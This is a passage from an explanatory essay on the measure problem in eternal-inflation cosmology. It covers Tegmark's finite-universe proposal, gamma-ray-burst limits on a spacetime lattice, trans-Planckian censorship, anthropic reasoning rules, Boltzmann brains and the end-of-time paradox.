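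Tegmark says to take the argument "with a grain of salt", because a different relation between energy and speed could weaken the limit on $a$. Space also expands unevenly, and galaxies do not expand at all. If the degrees of freedom stay inside galaxies, people there could survive a Big Snap in intergalactic space. He thinks this makes the theory's problem worse, because most observers would then live after the snap, and the absence of strange effects in light from distant sources would be even harder to explain.

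### What newer observations do to the test

The limit on $a$ is now millions of times tighter. In October 2022 the Large High Altitude Air Shower Observatory (LHAASO) in China recorded more than 64,000 photons from GRB 221009A, the brightest burst ever seen. Their energies were 0.2 to 7 TeV, at least a million times the energy difference that Tegmark used. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, looked for delays that increase with the square of the energy. They express their result as an energy scale $E_{\mathrm{QG}}$ in the formula

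$$v = c\left[1 - \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{E}{E_{\mathrm{QG}}}\right)^2\right],$$

and find that it must exceed $6 \times 10^{-8}$ of the Planck energy, or about $7 \times 10^{11}$ GeV.

Neither paper converts this into a lattice spacing, but the arithmetic is short. Setting the two speed formulas equal gives $a = \sqrt{3}\,\hbar c/E_{\mathrm{QG}}$, so $a$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-28}$ metres. With the same fatal spacing as before, Tegmark's chance of $10^{-8}$ becomes

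$$\left(\frac{5 \times 10^{-28}}{10^{-19}}\right)^4 \approx 6 \times 10^{-34}.$$

Hua, Bi and colleagues (2025) analysed the same burst in *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High Energies Using LHAASO Observations of GRB221009A*. They searched for the correction to the arrival times that makes the flash look sharpest, and raised the limit to $1.49 \times 10^{12}$ GeV. The same conversion gives a spacing below $2.3 \times 10^{-28}$ metres and a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-35}$.

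Cosmic rays may limit the lattice spacing even more tightly. If energetic photons are slowed, they turn into particle pairs less readily, which changes how particle showers develop in the atmosphere. Martynenko, Rubtsov and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining Lorentz invariance violation from the depth of air-shower maximum*, obtain a scale of $6.5 \times 10^{18}$ GeV, equivalent to a spacing of about three Planck lengths, but they describe their work as a toy analysis and warn against reading it as an experimental limit. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (2026) uses photons of up to 3.7 PeV, about 500 times the highest energy in the LHAASO burst sample, but it does not constrain the lattice because it limits only theories in which higher-energy photons travel faster.

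Tegmark's caveat about other relations between energy and speed can also work against him. Mlodinow and Brun (2025), in *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation*, study a lattice on which the change in speed is proportional to the energy rather than its square. The change is then much larger at the energies astronomers can observe, and the burst data limit the spacing to roughly the Planck length. But in their model the effect depends on the light's direction and vanishes along certain planes of the lattice, so a single burst might not reveal it.

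A constant $N$ has another problem, which does not depend on how one weights observers. By Tegmark's figures, our region has grown from $10^{-28}$ to $10^{26}$ metres, a factor of $10^{54}$. If the spacing today is below $5 \times 10^{-28}$ metres and no grains have appeared, then during inflation it was below about $10^{-81}$ metres, about 46 powers of ten smaller than the Planck length. Keeping $N$ constant therefore requires structure far below the Planck length, yet a main reason for doubting an infinite $N$ was the suspicion that no such structure exists.

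### Finite universes and their cutoffs

Linde and Noorbala (2010) argue in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* that the measure problem can arise even in a finite universe, where the order of counting doesn't matter.

In their toy model, the inflaton starts at the centre of a symmetrical hill and goes left or right with equal probability. It rolls along a gentle shoulder, where inflation continues, and comes to rest in a valley. The two valleys have the same physics, but the right-hand shoulder is longer and gives $d$ extra e-foldings of inflation. Space is finite and both kinds of region eventually collapse, so the total number of galaxies is finite. In a second version, the field starts in a dip at the top of the hill and has to tunnel out. The space still in the dip expands faster than it decays, so inflation is eternal.

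Linde and Noorbala calculate the ratio of galaxies on the right to galaxies on the left under four measures. The causal diamond is a kind of causal-patch measure. $H_0$ is the expansion rate in the dip, and $H_s$ is the rate on the shoulders.

| Measure | Finite universe | Eternal inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Proper time | $e^{3d}$ | $e^{-3(H_0/H_s)d}$ |
| Scale factor | $e^{3d}$ | 1 |
| Causal diamond | $e^{3d}$ if inflation is short, 1 if it is long | 1 |
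| Stationary | $e^{3d}$ | $e^{3d}$ |

In the finite universe, simply counting galaxies gives a right-to-left ratio of $e^{3d}$, the ratio of the two volumes. With five extra e-foldings ($d = 5$), galaxies on the right are about three million times as numerous. The causal diamond measure gives a different ratio when inflation is long, because it excludes everything beyond one observer's reach. Comparing the two sides at a single moment of scale-factor time is also a problem. Galaxies on the right form after space has stretched much further, so at any such moment one side may have galaxies while the other has none.

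This problem is milder than dividing infinity by infinity, because a complete count exists and the measures disagree only when someone chooses not to use it. Three of the four measures agree in the finite universe, which gives Tegmark some support. But the model also shows that finiteness does not settle whether galaxies that nobody here could ever observe should affect our expectations. Only the stationary measure gives the same answer in both versions. Linde and Noorbala find this intriguing but do not think it refutes the other three, which physicists devised for eternal inflation.

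A physical end to space raises a different difficulty because, as Tegmark says of the Big Snap, it plays a similar role to the cutoffs in the measure problem. If the grains are equally spaced across some early surface, every region snaps after stretching by the same factor, so the Big Snap is in effect a scale-factor cutoff, which happens to pass the temperature test. But suppose space ended everywhere at the same proper time instead. The universe would be finite, and one could in principle count everyone in it, but if inflation had gone on long enough, nearly all of them would live in extremely young regions. The coolness problem would then be a real feature of the population, not the result of a bad method.

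A finite universe therefore has definite probabilities, but they may not match what we observe. They depend on when and how space ends, and they may also depend on how inflation began, because the count stops at a finite size.

### Physical limits on inflation

Other physicists have kept the continuum and looked for a law that would stop inflation before it became eternal. One idea starts from the entropy of de Sitter space, which is space expanding exponentially at a steady rate. Guleryuz (2026), in *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship*, reports that this entropy limits the number of e-foldings, and the volume produced, when inflation is not eternal. These limits are loose because they grow in proportion to the entropy, which is nearly $10^{12}$ if space expands at $10^{-5}$ of the Planck rate. They also apply only to inflation that ends, so they do not show that inflation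 must end.

The trans-Planckian censorship conjecture is much stricter. Inflation stretches tiny quantum fluctuations until they cross the horizon and freeze, and some of these later become galaxies. The conjecture says that no fluctuation that was ever shorter than the Planck length may do this. Inflation can then last for at most

$$\ln \frac{M_{\mathrm{Pl}}}{H_{\mathrm{end}}}$$

e-foldings, where $M_{\mathrm{Pl}}$ is the Planck scale and $H_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the expansion rate when inflation ends. At $10^{-5}$ of the Planck rate this allows only 11 or 12 e-foldings, far too few to explain our universe. Inflation must therefore have happened at a much lower energy, below about $6 \times 10^8$ GeV rather than the usual $10^{15}$ GeV or so. The limit is then about 45 e-foldings, which is just enough, since inflation at lower energies needs fewer. It would also have produced extremely weak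 gravitational waves, so detecting waves from inflation would count heavily against the conjecture.

Censorship also bears on Tegmark's three options. According to *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025), it means physicists need not add new modes to their theory as space expands, because modes that began below the Planck length stay hidden.

The conjecture is unproved and disputed. *On the Origin and Fate of Our Universe* (2025) considers it better motivated than a related conjecture that forbids even temporary de Sitter space. The evidence for it is strongest where the fields of string theory take extreme values. In *TCC in the interior of moduli space and its implications*, Bedroya, Lu and Steinhardt (2024) extend the argument to ordinary values and conclude that the conjecture may rule out inflation in all solutions to string theory. But they assume that the approximate theory physicists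 use must remain valid in the distant future. *Cosmological history after higher dimensional inflation* (2026) also says that a finite period of inflation at ordinary values requires extra assumptions, including some about the universe's future.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may not rule out eternal inflation. When space inflates while stuck in a dip, as in the toy model, its volume grows forever if any given point escapes less often than three times per e-folding, on average. If the conjecture applies to the average time a point spends inflating, it requires only about one escape per 45 e-foldings. A dip from which points escape once every ten e-foldings would then satisfy the conjecture and still inflate eternally.

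Guleryuz shows that the answer depends on what the limit applies to. A limit on the path of a single observer permits eternal inflation on a slope of any steepness, provided that the path normally ends a little before the limit. A limit on everything that grows from one initial patch excludes eternal inflation in nearly all cases, because a few of the many descendants would almost certainly still be inflating when the limit was reached. The conjecture's wording, which covers all fluctuations, fits the second reading better, but some of the arguments for it concern a single observer. Guleryuz does not choose between them. The second reading would give Tegmark what he wants from inflation without removing the continuum from physics, although it would not make space finite if space was infinite to begin with.

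### Regulating infinity without denying it

One can also accept an infinite multiverse and count only an early part of it. In *Computational complexity of the landscape II*, Denef, Douglas and colleagues (2017) imagine a quantum computer that simulates the multiverse. They measure cosmic time by the number of elementary operations the computer has performed, so a universe comes early if it takes few operations to produce. The computer searches for a hospitable universe, one whose physics allows matter, structure and some kind of chemistry, and stops at the first it finds. Because the simulated multiverse develops partly at random, different runs find different universes, and the probability of each kind is the fraction of runs in which it comes first.

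The search can also abandon any universe that takes too long to decay. This removes a major source of trouble, because very long-lived universes dominate most other measures and are where Boltzmann brains would form. The exact time limit need not matter much, because these lifetimes are so long. Denef and colleagues report that their measure also avoids the youngness paradox.

Their approach replaces the choice of a clock with other choices: the starting conditions, the definition of "hospitable", the design of the computer and the program it runs. They hope that requiring the search to use as little computation as possible will settle most of these. A more basic objection is that the multiverse continues after the search ends and produces infinitely many later hospitable universes, whose inhabitants could use the same reasoning to conclude that they live in the first. Denef and colleagues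 deliberately replace the assumption that our universe is a common type with the assumption that it was easy to make.

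## What does the measure problem do to anthropic reasoning?

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers. Tegmark accepts a weak form of it, the minimalistic anthropic principle, which says that when physicists test a theory against data, "ignoring selection effects can give incorrect conclusions". A selection effect is a bias in what we can observe. Nobody measures dark energy in a region where no galaxy ever formed, so a theory should be compared with what its observers would see rather than with an average over all of space. Tegmark knew of nobody who disagreed with this principle. But it doesn't specify how much weight each observer should get, and when there are infinitely many observers, assigning those weights runs into the measure problem.

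### Two rules for reasoning as an observer

In a large enough universe, almost every possible observation occurs somewhere. If two theories both guarantee that someone measures a background temperature of 2.73 K, the mere fact that someone has measured it favours neither. Using the measurement to choose between them requires what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002), calls cosmology's missing link to observation.

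Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, illustrate the link with a hotel. You and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms. You remember reading either that all the rooms but one are red or that only one is red, and you think these equally likely. You pick a room at random and find that it is red. The fact that your own room is red favours the mostly red hotel by 20 to 1. The fact that someone is in a red room favours neither possibility, because it was certain either way. Evidence like the first fact, about one's own place in the world, is called self-locating.

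Two rules extend this reasoning to the universe. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class. Suppose that under theory $T$ this class has $n$ members, of whom $n_E$ have your evidence $E$. Then

$$P(T \mid E) \propto P(T)\,\frac{n_E}{n},$$

where $P(T)$ is your credence in the theory beforehand. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also treats your existence as evidence for theories with more observers, which multiplies the right-hand side by $n$:

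$$P(T \mid E) \propto P(T)\,n_E .$$

In the hotel the two rules agree, because there are 21 guests either way.

With infinitely many observers, both numbers in SSA's fraction $n_E/n$ are infinite, so SSA gives no answer until someone chooses a measure. Under SIA, if one theory has $10^{30}$ observers with your evidence and another has infinitely many, the second gets all the credence, however implausible it seemed beforehand. Someone who applied SIA strictly would therefore reject Tegmark's finite universe without making any measurements. SIA also cannot rank two infinite theories, because it would have to compare infinity with infinity.

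In a finite universe, the fractions SSA relies on are well defined again, but SSA still requires a choice of reference class. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* points out that SSA can have strange implications, depending on who belongs to the class. One is the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in human history implies that humanity will probably end fairly soon. Bostrom later proposed sampling from moments of observers' lives instead of whole observers, and he accepts that the choice of class may always be partly subjective.

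SIA does not need a reference class, since $n$ cancels out, but it still favours larger worlds. If observers are equally common per unit volume, SIA favours a theory with five extra e-foldings of inflation over one without them by about three million to one. Even if every possible universe is finite, SIA needs either an upper limit on their size or prior credences that fall faster than the sizes grow. Suppose the candidates have 2, 4, 8 and so on observers like you, without limit, and the one with $2^k$ observers has prior credence $2^{-k}$. Each then gets the SIA weight $2^{-k} \times 2^k = 1$, and infinitely many equal weights have no finite total.

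### Weinberg's argument about dark energy

The best-known success of anthropic reasoning concerns the cosmological constant, which is the energy density of empty space. It is the simplest explanation of dark energy. Its value is more than 120 powers of ten below the Planck scale, the natural scale for such a quantity. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg argued that observers should expect a small value if the constant varies from one region to another.

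Galaxies form only if the cosmological constant is smaller in magnitude than about $10^{-123}$ in Planck units. A larger positive value makes space accelerate before matter can gather into galaxies, and a more negative value makes space collapse first. The allowed range is so narrow that almost any smooth distribution of values is practically flat across it, provided that zero is not a special value. The distribution seen from galaxies is then flat up to the point where galaxies become rare, whatever the underlying theory. Observers should find a value within a few powers of ten of that limit, and they have no reason to expect exactly zero.

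Astronomers later measured a value of about $9 \times 10^{-124}$. The physicist Ben Freivogel, who wrote the Nautilus essay on the multiverse, considers this prediction the best reason to believe arguments of this type. Schellekens (2013), in *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory*, recalls that few physicists paid attention for over a decade, because they believed the constant was zero and had no mechanism that could vary it. String theory then offered one, with perhaps $10^{500}$ possible kinds of empty space. Schellekens thinks it is beyond debate that life could not exist for most values of the constant, but he considers it an open question whether the constant varies and whether the argument can be made precise.

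Weinberg's argument needs many regions, but not infinitely many. If values of the cosmological constant are spread evenly over the Planck range, roughly $10^{123}$ regions are enough to expect one with a value as small as ours. Tegmark could therefore keep the argument in a finite universe, as long as inflation made enough regions before it stopped.

Tegmark's 2005 calculation exposed a different weakness in Weinberg's argument. Galaxies grow from slight differences in density in the early universe, whose typical size $Q$ is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ in our region. Where $Q$ is larger, matter collapses into galaxies earlier, before dark energy can stop it. The largest density of dark energy that still allows galaxies is proportional to $Q^3$, so making $Q$ ten times larger raises the limit a thousandfold. Weinberg's argument works well if $Q$ is the same everywhere, but if $Q$ varies, regions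 where it is large can form galaxies across a much wider range of dark energy densities, and more observers live there.

In the models that Tegmark considers most natural, inflation alone makes every power of ten in $Q$ about equally likely. Requiring galaxies makes a region with three times our $Q$ about 30 times as likely as one like ours, and a region with ten times our $Q$ about 1,000 times as likely. He calls this the smoothness problem, because these odds make our universe surprisingly smooth.

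Other requirements for life limit $Q$ only loosely. Below about $10^{-6}$ gas cools too slowly to form stars, and above about $10^{-4}$ passing stars disturb the orbits of planets. Tegmark tried a toy model in which inflation produces values between these limits with probability density proportional to $Q^n$. Each power of ten in $Q$ then gets a weight proportional to $Q^{n+1}$ from inflation and $Q^3$ from galaxy formation, for a total weight proportional to $Q^{n+4}$. Most observers therefore live near the upper limit if $n$ is well above $-4$ and near the lower limit if $n$ is well below it. The dark energy density they would typically measure differs by a factor of a million between the two limits.

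His natural models have $n \approx -1$ and tend to predict orders of magnitude too much dark energy. Weinberg's argument still works if $n$ is near $-4$, if inflation predicts a $Q$ close to ours everywhere, or if life is much more sensitive to $Q$ than it appears. Tegmark found no compelling reason for any of these. A finite universe would not solve the problem, which comes from letting a second quantity vary.

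### Boltzmann brains as a test

The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested in 1895 that our orderly world might be a rare fluctuation in a universe that is mostly in uniform equilibrium. By 1931, the astronomer Arthur Eddington had objected that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. A fluctuation that makes our solar system alone is much likelier than one that also makes all the other stars, so typical observers should see a blank sky. The smallest fluctuation that produces an observer makes only a Boltzmann brain, a lone brain with false memories.

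In eternal inflation, whether Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers depends on the measure. Don Page drew attention in 2006 to the danger that they might. Freivogel and Raphael Bousso then used this as a test, rejecting any measure under which we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains. Freivogel reports that such tests eliminated many proposals and brought specialists close to agreement on one solution, until the end-of-time paradox appeared.

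Rejecting a measure for its predictions is clearly legitimate in the case of the coolness problem, where the predicted temperature disagrees with the measured one. Boltzmann brains are harder to exclude by observation, because some of them would have exactly our memories. Freivogel replies that the world such a brain imagines should dissolve in the next instant, and ours does not. But a brain that had just formed would also seem to remember a long, stable past.

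A better reason is that the conclusion undermines the evidence for it. The evidence for inflation comes from telescopes and experiments, so anyone who decides that their memories of these are false has no grounds left for trusting the calculation that led to that conclusion. This justifies refusing to believe the theory and the measure together, but it does not show which of them is wrong. If physicists use such tests to choose a measure that agrees with what they already know, that agreement no longer counts as a successful prediction.

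The test relies on indifference, the principle that you should give equal credence to being each of the observers who share your evidence. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine an alternative, bias, which lets you favour being an ordinary observer even if Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. Bias protects everyday knowledge, and a strong enough bias would let a measure full of Boltzmann brains pass the test. But they find that bias conflicts with natural ideas about deferring to known chances, and with reflection, the principle that your beliefs now should match those you expect to hold later.

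Finiteness could even make the problem worse. Freivogel argues that if the universe has only a finite number of possible states, it will behave like Boltzmann's gas and we should be Boltzmann brains. Tegmark proposes a fixed, finite number of degrees of freedom, which would plausibly mean a finite number of states. Freivogel's argument requires an enormous amount of time, so Tegmark could escape it if a Big Snap came before the brains outnumbered ordinary observers, but he would then need time to be finite as well as space.

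### The end-of-time paradox

Guth and Vanchurin came up with the paradox that spoiled the near agreement. In one version, an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two people will sleep for a minute and which for an hour. You are one of them, and you wake without knowing how long you slept. Since the coin was fair, the chance that you slept for a minute should be 1/2.

Under a global time cutoff, we count everyone in the multiverse who wakes from such an experiment before a fixed time. If the multiverse grows by a factor $Z$ in the 59 minutes between the two alarms, $Z$ times as many short sleeps as long ones finish before the cutoff. The chance that you had a short sleep is therefore $Z/(Z+1)$, which is close to 1 if $Z$ is large.

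Freivogel explains the effect with a population on Earth that doubles every 30 years forever. A fixed share of people enter the experiment each day and sleep for either 1 year or 100. Those who wake today from the long sleep entered 99 years before those who wake from the short one, when the population was about a tenth as large. So about ten people wake from the short sleep for each one who wakes from the long one.

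Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, treat the cutoff as a real end of time, so some long sleepers never wake. If you do wake, you learn that time has not ended yet, which is more likely if you slept briefly.

A fixed fraction of all lives runs into the cutoff however far in the future it is placed, because the population keeps growing exponentially. Under a scale-factor cutoff, observers reach it at a rate of about 3 per e-folding. Half of them would reach it within 0.23 e-foldings, or about 3.3 billion years at the present rate of expansion. Bousso and colleagues obtain 3.7 billion years for the causal-patch measure. Under a proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second, which is another form of the youngness paradox.

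Bousso and colleagues defend this reading by imagining two growing civilisations. In one, births eventually stop and everybody lives out a full life. In the other, a comet kills everyone. A sample taken before either event looks the same in both cases, and only the complete population reveals whether people die prematurely. But an infinite multiverse has no complete population with definite fractions, so the cutoff has to define the population. They therefore argue that nobody can dismiss the people it cuts off as an accident of sampling.

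Their conclusion depends on three assumptions: inflation is eternal, a geometric cutoff defines probabilities, and probabilities are relative frequencies among observers. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny at least one of them. By 2017 Freivogel himself was writing that no one thinks time suddenly ends in universes like ours, and he took the result as a sign that major pieces of physics are missing. However, physicists cannot simply ignore the lives that the cutoff interrupts. The causal-patch measure predicts a suitable cosmological constant because dark energy drives matter out of the patch, so later generations, from whose viewpoint time has ended, hardly count.

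In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin instead treat the cutoff as a step in calculating a limit, after which it disappears. About half of the whole numbers up to $N$ exceed $N$ when doubled. This remains true as $N$ grows, even though every whole number can be doubled. In the same way, everyone in an endless multiverse eventually wakes.

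On this reading the odds change because the order of counting changes. Short and long sleeps alternate when the sleepers are listed in the order they fall asleep, but short sleeps come up more often when the same infinite set of people is listed in the order they wake. Guth and Vanchurin call this time-delay bias. If you go back to sleep without learning anything, and wake again just over an hour after the coin toss whichever sleep you had, your probability of having been the short sleeper returns to 1/2. The experimenter, who stays awake, puts that probability at 1/2 throughout.

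They check their reading with bets and find no contradiction, as long as everyone uses the same measure. But this shows only that such measures are consistent. Their reading still has the consequence Olum objected to in his tiger example, that probabilities change although nobody learns anything. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the paradox as an argument against every measure that relies on a geometric cutoff.

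In a finite population, the share of people who wake after a short sleep is definite, but it depends on how the population stops growing. Freivogel compares two endings. If births stop but every experiment runs to completion, half of those who ever wake had a short sleep. If a meteor kills everyone, most of those who ever woke had a short sleep. A Big Snap that destroyed everyone would resemble the meteor case. Tegmark's finite universe would resolve the paradox, but it could do so because time really would end.

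### Do we have to assume that we are typical?

Most of these arguments rely on typicality, the assumption that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from some class of observers. The black hole models that Tomberg and Dimopoulos studied in 2025 show how much can depend on this assumption. In these models, the regions that inflate eternally become baby universes behind black hole horizons, where nobody in a universe like ours could see them. These regions contain most of the total volume, so they determine what is typical if regions are weighted by volume. The case against the models requires this weighting, and Tomberg and Dimopoulos acknowledge that the word "typical" is crucial to it.

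The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected to this kind of reasoning in 2007. In a passage that Dorr and Arntzenius quote, they say that theories which guarantee at least one instance of our data "are indistinguishable no matter how many other exact copies of these data exist". The objection has some appeal, because if a theory predicted a vast number of aliens with bodies unlike ours, it would be foolish to reject it just because you are human.

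Dorr and Arntzenius nevertheless think that Hartle and Srednicki go too far. They imagine two theories of a vast but finite universe that differ about a physical constant. Under the first theory, 1 in 20 observers who measure the constant get 34.31, compared with 1 in 1,000 under the second. You measure it and get 34.31, which seems to favour the first theory by 50 to 1. But in a large enough universe, both theories all but guarantee that someone with your exact background gets this result. If that were the only relevant evidence, no experiment could decide between such theories. Because the universe in this example is finite, the dispute about typicality would remain even if our universe were finite. Dorr and Arntzenius add that Hartle and Srednicki's later work suggests a milder view, on which it is reasonable, but not compulsory, to ignore how many others share one's data.

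Dorr and Arntzenius's own proposal starts from a person's priors, the credences the person would have before any evidence. These should cover both what the universe is like and where the person is in it. A cosmological measure can then be understood as part of a reasonable prior. The published version of *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017) applies the framework to infinite populations too. On this view, physicists are looking for a reasonable prior, whereas in 2005 Tegmark expected to find the measure that nature follows. A prior belongs to a reasoner and may have no counterpart in nature. People can compare priors by their simplicity and consequences, as they do when they reject a measure because of Boltzmann brains. Dorr and Arntzenius do not require priors to be uniform, and they warn that uniform priors typically prevent people from learning anything from finite evidence.

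*Against Self-Location* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that neither indifference nor the other popular rules for self-locating credences are principles of pure reason. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which several equally natural ways of choosing a line across a circle "at random" give different probabilities. If this is right, much of the reasoning about multiverses and Boltzmann brains loses its justification, even in a large finite universe.

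The philosopher John Norton concludes that probability is the wrong tool for eternal inflation, which he compares to a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. If no ticket is special, renumbering the tickets should not affect anyone's chances, yet renumbering can turn the even numbers into the multiples of ten. The two sets must then have the same chance, which no ordinary probability allows. Vanchurin describes one unconventional rule that does treat infinite sets equally. It gives every infinite set probability 1 and every finite set probability 0, so the winning ticket is certain to be even and also certain to be odd. Tegmark agrees with Norton that eternal inflation lacks definite probabilities, but he responds by rejecting infinity instead of probability. Norton's position would leave Weinberg's argument without support in an infinite multiverse, since infinitely many observers find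 a small cosmological constant and infinitely many find a larger one.
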